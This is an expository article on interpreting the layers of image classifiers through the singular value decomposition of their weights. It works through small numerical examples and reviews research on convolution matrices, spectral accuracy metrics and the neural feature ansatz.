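# Singular vectors of image-model layers as visual features

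## Image classifiers, their layers and the singular value decomposition

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the picture through a long series of numerical steps. Engineers choose the kind and order of the steps, and training on example pictures sets the numbers inside them, called weights. There may be hundreds of millions of weights. Anyone can check the final scores against the picture, but the intermediate results are much harder to follow because they are long lists of numbers with no labels.

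Most of the weights in a network belong to linear transformations. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, splits any linear transformation into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the transformation amplifies the input direction. Researchers have asked whether these directions correspond to visual patterns that a person can recognise, such as edges, textures, colours or objects.

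### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels reaches the program as 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The three colour planes are called channels. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture slides, begins with about the simplest possible classifier. It puts the numbers in one long column $x$ and multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, which has 3,072 columns and a row for each of ten labels. A label's score is the dot product of its row with $x$, found by multiplying every pixel value by the matching weight and adding the results. Each row is in effect a template for its label, which is a weakness because one template for "truck" has to serve for trucks of every colour seen from every side.

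Multiplying by a table of weights is a linear map, which means that doubling the input doubles the output, and adding two inputs adds their outputs. Several linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single one, because the product of their tables is another table of weights. Networks therefore place nonlinear steps between them. The classic choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A layer is a linear map together with the nonlinear step that follows it, if there is one, and the *layer transformation* is the linear map alone. Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each output, but the SVD does not use it.

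Layers differ in which inputs each output depends on. In a fully connected layer, every output number (every neuron) has a weight for every input number. The ten-row table above is a layer of this kind, and it ignores which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional layer keeps the two-dimensional arrangement. In Li and colleagues' example, a filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels across all three colour channels, so it has 75 weights. The filter slides over the picture, and at each position the layer takes the dot product of the filter and the patch beneath it, called the receptive field of that position. A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 32 by 32 picture at 28 by 28 positions, so the result is a 28 by 28 map of where the picture resembles the filter. Six filters give six maps, which are the channels of the layer's output, so the next layer's filters must be six channels deep.

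In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) illustrate their method on a small classifier of handwritten digits with four linear layers. The input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, so it has one channel. A convolutional layer with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels turns it into 32 channels of 26 by 26, and ReLU follows. After a second convolution and another ReLU, a pooling step shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Two fully connected layers, with a ReLU between them, then produce ten scores, which the softmax formula converts into probabilities. ReLU and pooling have no weights, so everything the network has learned about digits is in the four linear maps and their biases, which is a good reason to decompose those maps.

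Li and colleagues note that transformers have displaced convolutional networks in most vision work since about 2021. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 patches of 16 by 16. Each patch is 768 numbers, which a linear map turns into a vector of fixed length (1,024 numbers in the "Large" version). An extra vector, the classification token, joins the sequence, and a classifying layer at the end computes the class scores from it. Between the linear map and the classifying layer, two kinds of block alternate. One applies two fully connected transformations to each patch separately, with a smooth relative of ReLU between them. The other, attention, moves information between patches.

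An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, write the output of one head as $AXW_{VO}$, where the rows of $X$ are the patch vectors. The matrix $A$ sets how much each patch takes from every other patch, and the network computes it anew for each picture. The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what information is passed along. For example, it might pick up redness at a patch showing an apple and add it to the classification token. Only $W_{VO}$ is a fixed linear map, so it is the part that an SVD can decompose without a picture.

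### The decomposition in three steps

The SVD writes a matrix as a product of three others:

$$W = USV^T$$

The columns of $V$ are the input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and the columns of $U$ are the output directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$. Within each set the directions have length one and stand at right angles to one another. $S$ holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every matrix has such a factorisation, including matrices that are not square. Applied to an input $x$, it reads

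$$Wx = s_1 (v_1 \cdot x)\, u_1 + s_2 (v_2 \cdot x)\, u_2 + \dots$$

*Singular Value Representation* (Meller and Berkouk, 2023) describes the decomposition as three steps. The first uses a dot product to measure how much of each input direction the input contains. The second multiplies each measurement by its singular value. The third multiplies each matching output direction by the result and adds these together to give the output. An input direction, its singular value and its output direction together make one singular component.

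People expect the top components to matter because they are ranked by how much $W$ stretches inputs along them. Of all inputs of length one, $W$ stretches $v_1$ the most, to length $s_1$. Of those at right angles to $v_1$, it stretches $v_2$ the most, and so on down the list.

Take a picture of only two pixels, left and right, and count brightness from mid-grey, so that a dark pixel has a negative value. Let the layer transformation be

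$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron looks at the left pixel only, and the second adds the two pixels with nearly equal weights. The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* works through this very matrix. The input directions are the eigenvectors of $W^TW$ (the vectors that $W^TW$ only stretches, without turning them), and the singular values are the square roots of the stretching factors. Here

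$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

which stretches (1, 1) by 45 and (1, −1) by 5. The full decomposition is this:

| Input direction | What it measures | Singular value | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | overall brightness | √45 ≈ 6.7 | (1, 3)/√10 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | contrast between left and right | √5 ≈ 2.2 | (3, −1)/√10 |

The layer amplifies brightness three times as much as contrast, which is hard to see from the four weights. To follow one picture through, let the left pixel be 2 and the right pixel 0. Both dot products come to √2. Scaling turns them into 3√10 and √10. Writing them along the output directions gives (3, 9) and (3, −1), and the sum is (6, 8), exactly what multiplying by $W$ gives directly. The matrix itself splits in the same way:

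$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece on the right responds only to brightness and the second only to contrast.

When vectors are written as columns, as above, the input directions are the *right* singular vectors. Gentile and colleagues write patch vectors as rows, so the input directions in their paper are the *left* singular vectors. The terms "input direction" and "output direction" avoid confusion because they don't depend on this choice.

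A singular value is a gain, so the top component contributes little if no real picture contains much of $v_1$, however large $s_1$ is. Gentile and colleagues make a similar point about attention heads, where the contribution of an output direction also depends on the attention table and on how well the incoming vectors line up with the input direction. The ranking still carries some information. Meller and Berkouk trained a small fully connected digit classifier to 94% accuracy, then deleted the lower-ranked components of its layers, which had no clear connection to the components of the neighbouring layer. Accuracy changed by no more than the random variation of about one percentage point. This is weak evidence about large networks, because they tested only one small network on an easy task.

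### Signs and ties

The SVD leaves two things open, and both matter to anyone who wants to look at a direction and say what it is.

One is the sign. Replacing both $v_i$ by $-v_i$ and $u_i$ by $-u_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The textbook chapter lists the contrast component of the two-pixel example as (−1, 1)/√2 with output (−3, 1)/√10, with the opposite signs to the table above, and both versions are right. The sign that a computer returns is arbitrary and depends on the algorithm. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, gave the same small matrix to two standard MATLAB routines and got opposite signs for three of the four components. They also decomposed a collection of face photographs, drawing 200 of 265 pictures at random for each run. On some runs the second component, and occasionally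 the third, came out as a photographic negative of its earlier version. They propose choosing the sign that makes a singular vector point the same way as most of the data it summarises.

The sign of a singular vector has consequences in a network that it lacks in plain linear algebra, because ReLU treats the two ends of a direction differently. When the two-pixel layer receives a picture with a bright left pixel and a dark right pixel, (1, −1), the linear map gives (3, −1), and ReLU turns that into (3, 0). The opposite picture, (−1, 1), gives (−3, 1) and then (0, 1). A single singular component can therefore send the next layer two signals, on different neurons and of different strengths, so both ends of the direction need interpreting. Praggastis and colleagues tried both and found positive responses to singular vectors more informative than negative ones, but unless someone fixes the signs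 first, which responses count as positive depends on the sign the software happened to return.

The SVD is also not unique when two singular values are equal. Any rotation of the two input directions within their shared plane, with the same rotation of the output directions, then gives an equally valid SVD. A layer that doubles both pixels has two equal singular values, so its input directions can be brightness and contrast, or "left pixel" and "right pixel". Praggastis and colleagues assume that nonzero singular values are never exactly equal, and say that this holds in practice.

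Near-ties are more worrying than exact ones. Compare these two layers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.99 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

No weight differs by more than 0.01 between the two layers, and both have singular values of 2.01 and 1.99. But the left-hand layer's input directions are the separate pixels, while the right-hand layer's are brightness and contrast. A little more training could turn one layer into the other with almost no change in the network's behaviour. When singular values are close together, an interpretation of a single direction is therefore less trustworthy than an interpretation of the subspace that the corresponding directions span.

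### Weights or activations

Bro and colleagues decomposed face photographs, and a researcher can decompose data from inside a network in the same way. The researcher runs many pictures through the network, records the outputs of one layer (its activations), stacks them into a matrix with one row per picture, and takes the SVD of that matrix. The resulting directions describe how the layer's outputs vary over those pictures. A researcher can also decompose the layer's weights, which requires no pictures.

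The two procedures can give different directions even in the two-pixel example. Suppose the right pixel is zero in every picture in the collection. The layer's outputs before ReLU are then all multiples of (3, 4), so a decomposition of these activations returns (3, 4)/5 as the only direction with a nonzero singular value. A decomposition of the weights still returns the output directions (1, 3)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10. Both results are correct, but the first describes the layer's outputs only for those pictures, while the second describes how the layer would transform any picture.

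Gentile and colleagues prefer to analyze weights because an account based on activations inherits the biases of the dataset that produced them. As with gains, the drawback is that weights alone don't show which inputs ever occur. Researchers who find directions from weights also often need data to interpret them. Praggastis and colleagues, for example, find their directions from the weights, then run pictures through the network to see which directions respond to which classes. Gentile and colleagues don't need pictures because they study CLIP, a network trained to place images and captions in one shared space, where they can compare a direction with the vectors of words. An ordinary classifier has no built-in word vectors for this comparison.

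### What "recognisable" could mean

The loosest sense is that a person can look at a picture of the direction, or at the words closest to it, and name the pattern, such as "green" or "vertical edge". This standard is the easiest to meet and the most likely to mislead, because people are good at finding patterns and a name can fit a handful of examples by luck.

A stricter test is to give only the name to a person who has not seen the direction and ask them to predict which of a set of new pictures will activate it. If a direction named "green" responds to the texture of lawns, the person will wrongly predict that green cars activate it and that dry grass does not. These errors show that a plausible name was wrong.

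The last standard is intervention, which means changing the direction inside the network and checking whether behaviour changes as its name would lead us to expect. The SVD makes the change easy, since each component has its own singular value to turn up or down. In the two-pixel example, setting the smaller singular value to zero changes the rows of the matrix to (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The layer now responds only to the sum of the pixels, as one would expect after deleting "contrast". In a real network the effect has to pass through many later layers, so a match between name and effect is less guaranteed and therefore better evidence. Gentile and colleagues apply the first standard and this last one. They name singular vectors in words, then amplify or suppress them and measure how CLIP's performance changes.

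A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. The network may also rely on a direction that fails all three because people have no word for it. Praggastis and colleagues object to starting from a list of human concepts because a network might separate its classes by legitimate features that nobody thought to list. They first look for the directions the network relies on and then try to name them.

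## Writing a convolution as a matrix

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-way tensor, an array with four indices (filter, channel, row and column). A layer with $d$ filters, each $k$ by $k$ pixels wide and $c$ channels deep, has $d \times c \times k \times k$ weights. An SVD needs a matrix, so a researcher must first arrange these weights into just rows and columns. Several arrangements describe the same layer exactly but have very different singular vectors. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) distinguishes the two main ones: the "window map", which acts on one patch of the picture at a time, and the "signal map", which acts on the whole picture at once.

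### One row for each filter

Since a filter takes the dot product of its $ck^2$ weights with each receptive field, the simplest arrangement writes each filter as a row. The result is a matrix $\overline{W}$ with $d$ rows and $ck^2$ columns, the *unfolding* of the tensor. If $\Psi(X)$ is a second table that holds every receptive field of the picture $X$ as a column, the whole layer is one multiplication:

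$$\overline{W}\,\Psi(X) = \overline{Y}$$

Each row of $\overline{Y}$ is one output channel, flattened into a vector. $\Psi(X)$ contains all the overlapping patches of the image, and $\overline{W}$ applies the same transformation to each patch separately.

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, used this matrix to make networks react less to small changes in a picture. During training, they penalized the largest singular value of each layer. They used the top pair of singular vectors only to calculate how the penalty should change the weights. Praggastis and colleagues used the same unfolding to interpret the vectors.

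An input direction of the unfolding has $ck^2$ entries, the same number as a filter, so it folds back into a pattern of $k$ by $k$ pixels and $c$ channels. An output direction has only $d$ entries, one for each output channel, and no height or width. Praggastis and colleagues show that the three steps of the SVD become three simpler layers. The first convolves its input with the input directions as filters, the second scales each resulting map, and the third mixes the maps pixel by pixel into output channels, using the output directions as weights.

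The first layer of their digit classifier shows this with numbers that are easy to follow. With 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and one input channel, its unfolding is a 32 by 9 matrix. Each filter fits at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so $\Psi(X)$ has 9 rows and 676 columns. The SVD gives nine input directions, each a pattern of 3 by 3 pixels. Taking the dot product of one pattern with all 676 receptive fields gives a response map of 26 by 26, which shows where the digit resembles that pattern. If $R_i$ is the response map of input direction $v_i$, output channel $h$ is

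$$Y_h = U_{h1}s_1R_1 + U_{h2}s_2R_2 + \dots + U_{h9}s_9R_9$$

Each of the 32 channels is a weighted sum of the same nine maps, and the weights for channel $h$ come from row $h$ of $U$. So we can see what this layer computes before the bias and ReLU by looking at nine maps instead of 32.

The description is no longer exact after ReLU. Praggastis and colleagues projected the layer's output after ReLU back onto the output directions to show how much ReLU weakens the signals. They rely on a result by Dittmer, King and Maass that in fully connected layers, only inputs strongly aligned with the top input directions persist through ReLU. They argue that this also holds for convolutional layers because the unfolding acts on a receptive field as a fully connected layer acts on its input.

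A patch of 3 by 3 pixels has nine numbers, so any nine directions at right angles, including the nine single pixels, can describe every possible patch. A layer with random weights also has nine patterns, so we can't infer much from their existence. Training determines how this layer's set of directions is rotated and how strongly the layer amplifies each one.

Deeper layers are more selective. VGG-16, a much larger classifier with 13 convolutional layers, has 64 filters in its second layer, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in 64 channels. Each receptive field therefore has 576 numbers, but the unfolding has only 64 singular values. Any part of a patch outside the 64 input directions doesn't affect the layer's output, so the subspace they span is itself informative about what the layer responds to. However, each direction has 64 channels, so a person can't view it directly as a picture.

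### One row for each filter at each position

The signal map acts on the whole picture, $c$ channels of $m$ by $m$ pixels, written as a single column of $cm^2$ numbers. Its matrix has one row for each output number, that is, for each filter at each position. Each row contains the filter's weights at the entries in its receptive field and zeros everywhere else. Neighbouring rows are shifted copies of one another, so the matrix is made up of Toeplitz blocks (blocks whose entries repeat along diagonals).

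A tiny example shows what this does to the singular vectors. Take a picture that is a single row of four pixels, and a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The unfolding is the matrix $(-1 \;\; 1)$. It has one input direction, (−1, 1)/√2, a step from dark to light, with singular value √2. For the whole-input matrix, suppose that the filter wraps around at the right-hand end and compares the last pixel with the first. Then the matrix is

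$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its decomposition has four components:

| Input direction | Pattern | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | narrow stripes | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | one broad wave | √2 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 | the same wave, shifted by one pixel | √2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | even brightness | 0 |

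The layer detects edges, and the unfolding's only input direction is an edge. The strongest whole-input direction is a set of stripes that fills the picture, because stripes have an edge at every position. None of the other whole-input directions is a single edge either.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) proved in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that this happens in every convolutional layer with wrap-around edges. A convolution treats all positions alike. If the input is a wave, each output channel is a weighted sum of shifted copies of that wave, which is always a wave of the same wavelength and orientation. The layer therefore handles each wave separately. For each wave, a small matrix with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel describes how strongly, and with what shift, each input channel contributes to each output channel. Sedghi and colleagues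 compute these matrices with a Fourier transform (the standard method for splitting a signal into waves), decompose each one, and pool the results. Every singular vector of the full matrix is a wave across the whole picture combined with a vector of channel strengths.

Such a direction cannot look like a corner, an eye or a patch of fur. The shapes of the waves do not depend on the weights, so anyone could list them before training. Training can change only the mixture of channels, the shifts between them and the ranking. The first layer of the digit classifier has a single input channel, so it has no mixture of channels to learn. With wrap-around edges, trained and untrained versions of this layer would have the same input directions in a different order.

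The problem of ties also arises with waves. Shifting a wave sideways does not change how much the layer amplifies it, so almost every singular value occurs at least twice, as √2 does in the table. Sedghi and colleagues report that, except in rare cases, there are only half as many distinct values as singular values. The exact position of a wave's bright bands is therefore arbitrary. One-pixel filters are an extreme case because they amplify all wavelengths equally. A single pixel is then as valid an input direction as a wave, and the SVD does not determine which to use.

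Real layers usually pad the picture with zeros or let the output shrink instead of wrapping around. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) treats the circular matrix as an approximation to the true Toeplitz one and adjusts its singular values to correct for the difference. In the four-pixel example, dropping the wrap-around row leaves three nonzero singular values, now all different, of about 1.85, 1.41 and 0.77. The strongest input direction becomes roughly (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27). Its stripes fade towards the ends but still extend over the whole picture.

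The whole-input matrix is the right one for some questions, such as how much a layer can amplify a signal. Sedghi and colleagues studied this because signals that grow or shrink at every layer make deep networks hard to train. The unfolding gives the wrong number here (√2 instead of 2 in the example) because it treats each patch separately, whereas neighbouring patches share pixels and their responses add up. Computing the singular values of the whole-input matrix used to be impractical. A direct SVD takes on the order of $c^3m^6$ steps when a layer has $c$ input and $c$ output channels, while the Fourier method takes about $c^2m^2(c + \log m)$. With 64 channels and a picture of 32 by 32, that is roughly a million times fewer steps. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) presents a more recent method that also computes the singular vectors.

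Praggastis and colleagues reject the whole-input matrix for interpretation. They compare the two matrices through their tables of dot products between rows. For the unfolding, the table has $d$ rows and $d$ columns and shows how similar each filter is to every other. For the whole-input matrix, the table repeats those numbers once for every position and adds many entries that compare a filter in one place with a filter in another. They find the meaning of the added entries unclear, but these entries do reflect the pixels that neighbouring patches share, which is why stripes have a singular value of 2. Still, a person looking for visual patterns wants to know what the filters respond to, rather than how positions overlap. A simpler reason to prefer the unfolding is that it depends only on the weights, while the whole-input matrix changes with the size of the picture.

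### Output channels merged with positions

The unfolding puts the filter's height and width on the input side. Meller and Berkouk point out that these dimensions could go on the output side instead, giving a matrix with $dk^2$ rows and $c$ columns. They call the decomposition of the unfolding the SVR, for singular value representation, and the decomposition of this other matrix the co-SVR. In the co-SVR, the layer first mixes the input channels at each pixel, then scales the mixtures, and then applies patch-sized filters.

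An input direction of the co-SVR is therefore a list of $c$ numbers with no height or width. In the first layer of a network for colour photographs, it would be a mixture of red, green and blue, so it could represent "red minus green" but not "vertical edge". In the first layer of the digit classifier, the matrix would have 288 rows and one column, and the SVD would return a single component whose output direction contains all 32 filters. Meller and Berkouk consider the co-SVR less informative because it favours features that matter for a layer's output over features that matter for its input, while data flows from input to output. They suggest using the co-SVR to study training, when corrections to the weights travel backwards through the network and reach each layer from its output side.

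Meller and Berkouk did find one use for the unfolding and the co-SVR together. An output direction of the unfolding in one layer and an input direction of the co-SVR in the next both have one entry per channel between the layers, so a dot product compares them directly. In a version of VGG trained with batch normalisation (a step that rescales each channel), the directions with negligible singular values in the second layer matched those in the third. This was unexpected, since such directions hardly affect the network's output. Each channel of the second layer clearly belonged to one group of directions, and Meller and Berkouk conclude that an engineer could delete the channels in the negligible groups without changing what the network does.

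### Testing the choice on singular values

Praggastis and colleagues wanted more than a conceptual reason for choosing the unfolding, and they took their test from Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*. Martin and Mahoney set out to predict how accurate a network is from its weights alone, without any pictures. For each layer they compute the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^TW$, divided by the number of rows of $W$. These are the squared singular values up to a constant factor. They draw a histogram of the eigenvalues and fit a power law to it:

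$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. With $\alpha = 2$, doubling $\lambda$ makes an eigenvalue four times rarer, and with $\alpha = 4$ it makes it sixteen times rarer. A small exponent means a heavy tail, in which a few directions have far larger gains than the rest. Martin and Mahoney take this as a sign that the layer has absorbed correlations from its training data. Their metric for a whole network of $N_L$ layers is a weighted average,

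$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{N_L}\sum_l \alpha_l \log \lambda_l^{\max}$$

where $\lambda_l^{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of layer $l$. A lower value should mean a better network. They computed it for more than 50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and report that it correlates very well with test accuracy within many families of related networks.

To compute the metric for convolutional layers, Martin and Mahoney divided the tensor into many small matrices and added up their terms. Praggastis and colleagues take these matrices to be the single channels of the filters, and doubt that anyone can fit a power law to matrices so small. A 3 by 3 matrix has only three singular values. They recomputed the metric with the unfolding and with the whole-input matrix for three families of networks (ResNeXt, FD-MobileNet and MeNet) on which the original version had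 given mixed results. The unfolding predicted accuracy better than the original version and considerably better than the whole-input matrix. They show this in plots with a fitted line for each family, but do not quantify the difference in the text.

They also compared the two matrices layer by layer in VGG-16. The table gives half of the layers they list.

| Layer | Singular values, unfolding | Singular values, whole input | Exponent, unfolding | Exponent, whole input |
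|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 3.21 million | 1.66 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 128 | 6.42 million | 1.87 | 4.48 |
| 6 | 256 | 3.21 million | 2.07 | 3.42 |
| 7 | 256 | 3.21 million | 4.42 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 512 | 1.61 million | 3.03 | 2.28 |
| 13 | 512 | 1.61 million | 4.02 | 1.75 |

The number of directions is a good practical argument for the unfolding, because a person can look through 64 directions but not three million. The exponents are much less decisive. Praggastis and colleagues stress the first layer, where the unfolding has a heavy tail and the whole-input matrix does not. The unfolding also has the smaller exponent in layers 2 to 6, but the whole-input matrix has the smaller one in layers 7 to 13. Later work on the theory puts the exponents of well-trained layers between 2 and 6. The whole-input matrix does slightly better by that standard, with 11 of the 12 listed layers in the range, compared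 with nine for the unfolding.

Sedghi and colleagues limited the singular values of a network's convolutional layers during training, which cut its error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 6.2% to 5.3%. Limiting the singular values of the unfolding instead gave the same best accuracy.

### Why predicting accuracy says little about the directions

Even if the metric built on the unfolding predicted accuracy perfectly, we couldn't use it to judge whether the singular vectors are recognisable, because the formula for $\hat{\alpha}$ contains only singular values. If we take a trained layer $USV^T$, keep $S$, and replace $U$ and $V$ with random sets of perpendicular directions, the metric stays the same, but every pattern the layer had learned is gone.

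Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, built untrained networks in almost this way, with random directions and chosen singular values. Networks with exponents in the supposedly good range classified digits no better than the others. They also trained 100 fully connected digit classifiers to about 97% accuracy, then replaced one layer at a time with random weights. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but a fair number of the networks still had a supposedly good exponent of around 5 in the replaced layer. They repeated this on ImageNet with the convolutional network ResNet34 and a vision transformer, and found practically no correlation between a randomised layer's exponent and the network's accuracy.

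Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, defend the metric in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026). They derive a related measure from a statistical model of training and find that it tracks quality across ImageNet classifiers and two families of language models. The two results can be reconciled, because a metric can track accuracy across networks trained in the usual ways and still fail once somebody tampers with a layer. The disagreement matters little for visual features, since Wilson and colleagues' measure also uses only the eigenvalues, and only those of the final layer, which in an image classifier is normally fully connected.

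The step from singular values to singular vectors is an assumption in this literature. *SETOL* (2025), a later theoretical work in the same line, states as a key assumption that the parts of a layer that generalise to new data are concentrated in the singular vectors of the heavy tail. Praggastis and colleagues reason that if the heavy tail reflects correlations extracted from the data, then the features should correlate with the corresponding singular vectors.

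In one experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the singular values of a digit classifier at the start and let training change only the singular vectors. The networks reached about 90% accuracy whether the fixed exponents lay between 2 and 6 or between 18 and 20. This is below the 97% from ordinary training, but most of what these networks learned must be in their singular vectors, because nothing else in the layer matrices could change. Accuracy depends on all the vectors together, however, so it doesn't show whether any one of them responds to a stroke or loop that a person would recognise.

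## Singular vectors that can be displayed directly as images

Looking at a singular vector is the simplest way to find out whether it matches a recognisable pattern. This is easiest when the input direction has one entry for every pixel value, because it can then be displayed as an image. Negative entries need a colour convention, such as blue for positive and red for negative. First layers always have such input directions. Some algebra makes the same approach work for layers with a nonlinear step and for layers deep inside a network.

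### Patch filters in the vision transformer

Dosovitskiy and colleagues inspected the linear map that turns image patches into vectors in a version of their "Large" network that uses 32-by-32-pixel patches. Each of the matrix's 1,024 rows is a filter that can be reshaped into a colour tile. They displayed the filters' top principal components. These are the matrix's input singular vectors, except that standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average filter from every row.

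They describe the components as resembling plausible basis functions for the fine structure within a patch. Basis functions are simple patterns that reproduce more complicated ones when added together in the right strengths, as JPEG compression builds blocks of a photograph from cosine waves. This is a weaker claim than that each component detects something, because a good basis for small patches would suit almost any photographs, whatever labels the network had to learn. They also made the comparison only by eye.

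The sign of a component matters less here than in most layers. The next step adds a vector that encodes the patch's position, with no ReLU in between, so positive and negative components pass through equally well.

### The neural feature ansatz

A first layer may strongly amplify a pattern that has little effect on the network's final output, because later layers can cancel it. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that in trained networks, the patterns that are amplified more also affect the output more.

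Take a network with a single output $f$, such as a score for "smiling". Its gradient $\nabla f(x)$ has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a square matrix, and averaging over $n$ training pictures gives the average gradient outer product:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^T$$

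For a direction $z$ of length one, $z^TGz$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the picture moves along $z$. The top eigenvector of $G$ is therefore the small change to a picture that affects the output most, as Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, explain. The ansatz (an educated guess about the form of an answer) is that after training

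$$W^TW \propto G^{\alpha}$$

for some positive $\alpha$, where $W$ is the first layer's matrix. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ in 2022, and later work often uses 1/2. The exponent makes no difference to the pictures, because raising $G$ to a power changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors or their order. If the ansatz held exactly, the top input direction of the first layer would be the most influential pattern in the picture.

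Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, by training fully connected classifiers to detect five o'clock shadows, neckties, smiles and rosy cheeks. The correlation between $W^TW$ and $G$ ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiles. The top eigenvectors of the two matrices looked identical and highlighted relevant parts of the photograph. But a correlation between whole matrices mostly reflects their largest eigenvalues, so these figures are weak evidence about the lower-ranked patterns.

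A kernel machine, which is not a neural network, produced nearly the same pictures. Kernel machines predict by measuring how similar a new example is to the training examples, and this one updated its measure of similarity using $G$. On 12 CelebA tasks, its top pattern had a correlation above 0.99 with the network's. The pattern therefore seems to come more from the photographs and the task than from anything specific to layered networks.

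For other experiments they displayed the diagonal of $W^TW$, whose entry for pixel value $j$ is

$$(W^TW)_{jj} = s_1^2 v_{1j}^2 + s_2^2 v_{2j}^2 + \dots$$

The heat map combines all the singular components and drops their signs. For a classifier of glasses, it showed the shape of a pair of glasses. For a lipstick classifier with 90.79% accuracy, it unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave every test face the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. Replacing the eyes instead lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. These results are good evidence for the heat map, but they don't test any individual singular vector. The heat maps are also unusually easy to read because CelebA faces are in roughly the same place in every photograph, so a given pixel nearly always falls on the same part of the face.

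A broader test on 121 tabular datasets gave a median correlation above 0.85. For this test, the researchers initialized the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted each layer's starting weights from its final ones. The correlation therefore applies to the changes made by training, whereas the SVD of an ordinary layer also includes its random starting weights. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) found that a change to the training rule could raise the correlation considerably at any chosen layer.

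Tansley and colleagues proved that the ansatz holds for networks of $L$ linear layers with no nonlinear steps between them, with $\alpha = 1/L$. Their proof assumes idealised training in which neighbouring layers start with matching singular values. Weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks the weights, makes the layers match eventually even if they don't at the start.

They also found a counterexample with ReLU, which needs only two pixels. Let the network add up the positive parts of the pixels:

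$$f(x) = \max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0)$$

Its first layer is the identity matrix, so $W^TW$ is the identity too and both singular values equal one. If all four combinations of light and dark pixels are equally common, then

$$G = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of $G$ are overall brightness, with eigenvalue 3/4, and contrast, with eigenvalue 1/4, so no power of $G$ is proportional to the identity. Brightness affects the output more than contrast does, but the SVD of the first layer cannot rank them because their singular values are equal. Wider networks that compute the same function can satisfy the ansatz.

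Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, replace the guess with a formula that must hold once training with weight decay has converged. At that point, the pull of weight decay on $W$ exactly balances the pull of the training data. Multiplying this balance by $W^T$ gives

$$W^TW = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\nabla \ell_i)\, x_i^T$$

where $\ell_i$ is the training error on picture $x_i$, $\nabla \ell_i$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. For the first layer of a digit classifier, the right-hand side had a correlation of 0.999 with $W^TW$, compared with 0.909 for the square root of $G$. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.896 and 0.722. The formula also implies that every input direction with a nonzero singular value is a weighted sum of training pictures. This may be part of the reason why the first layers of face classifiers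 have directions that look like parts of faces.

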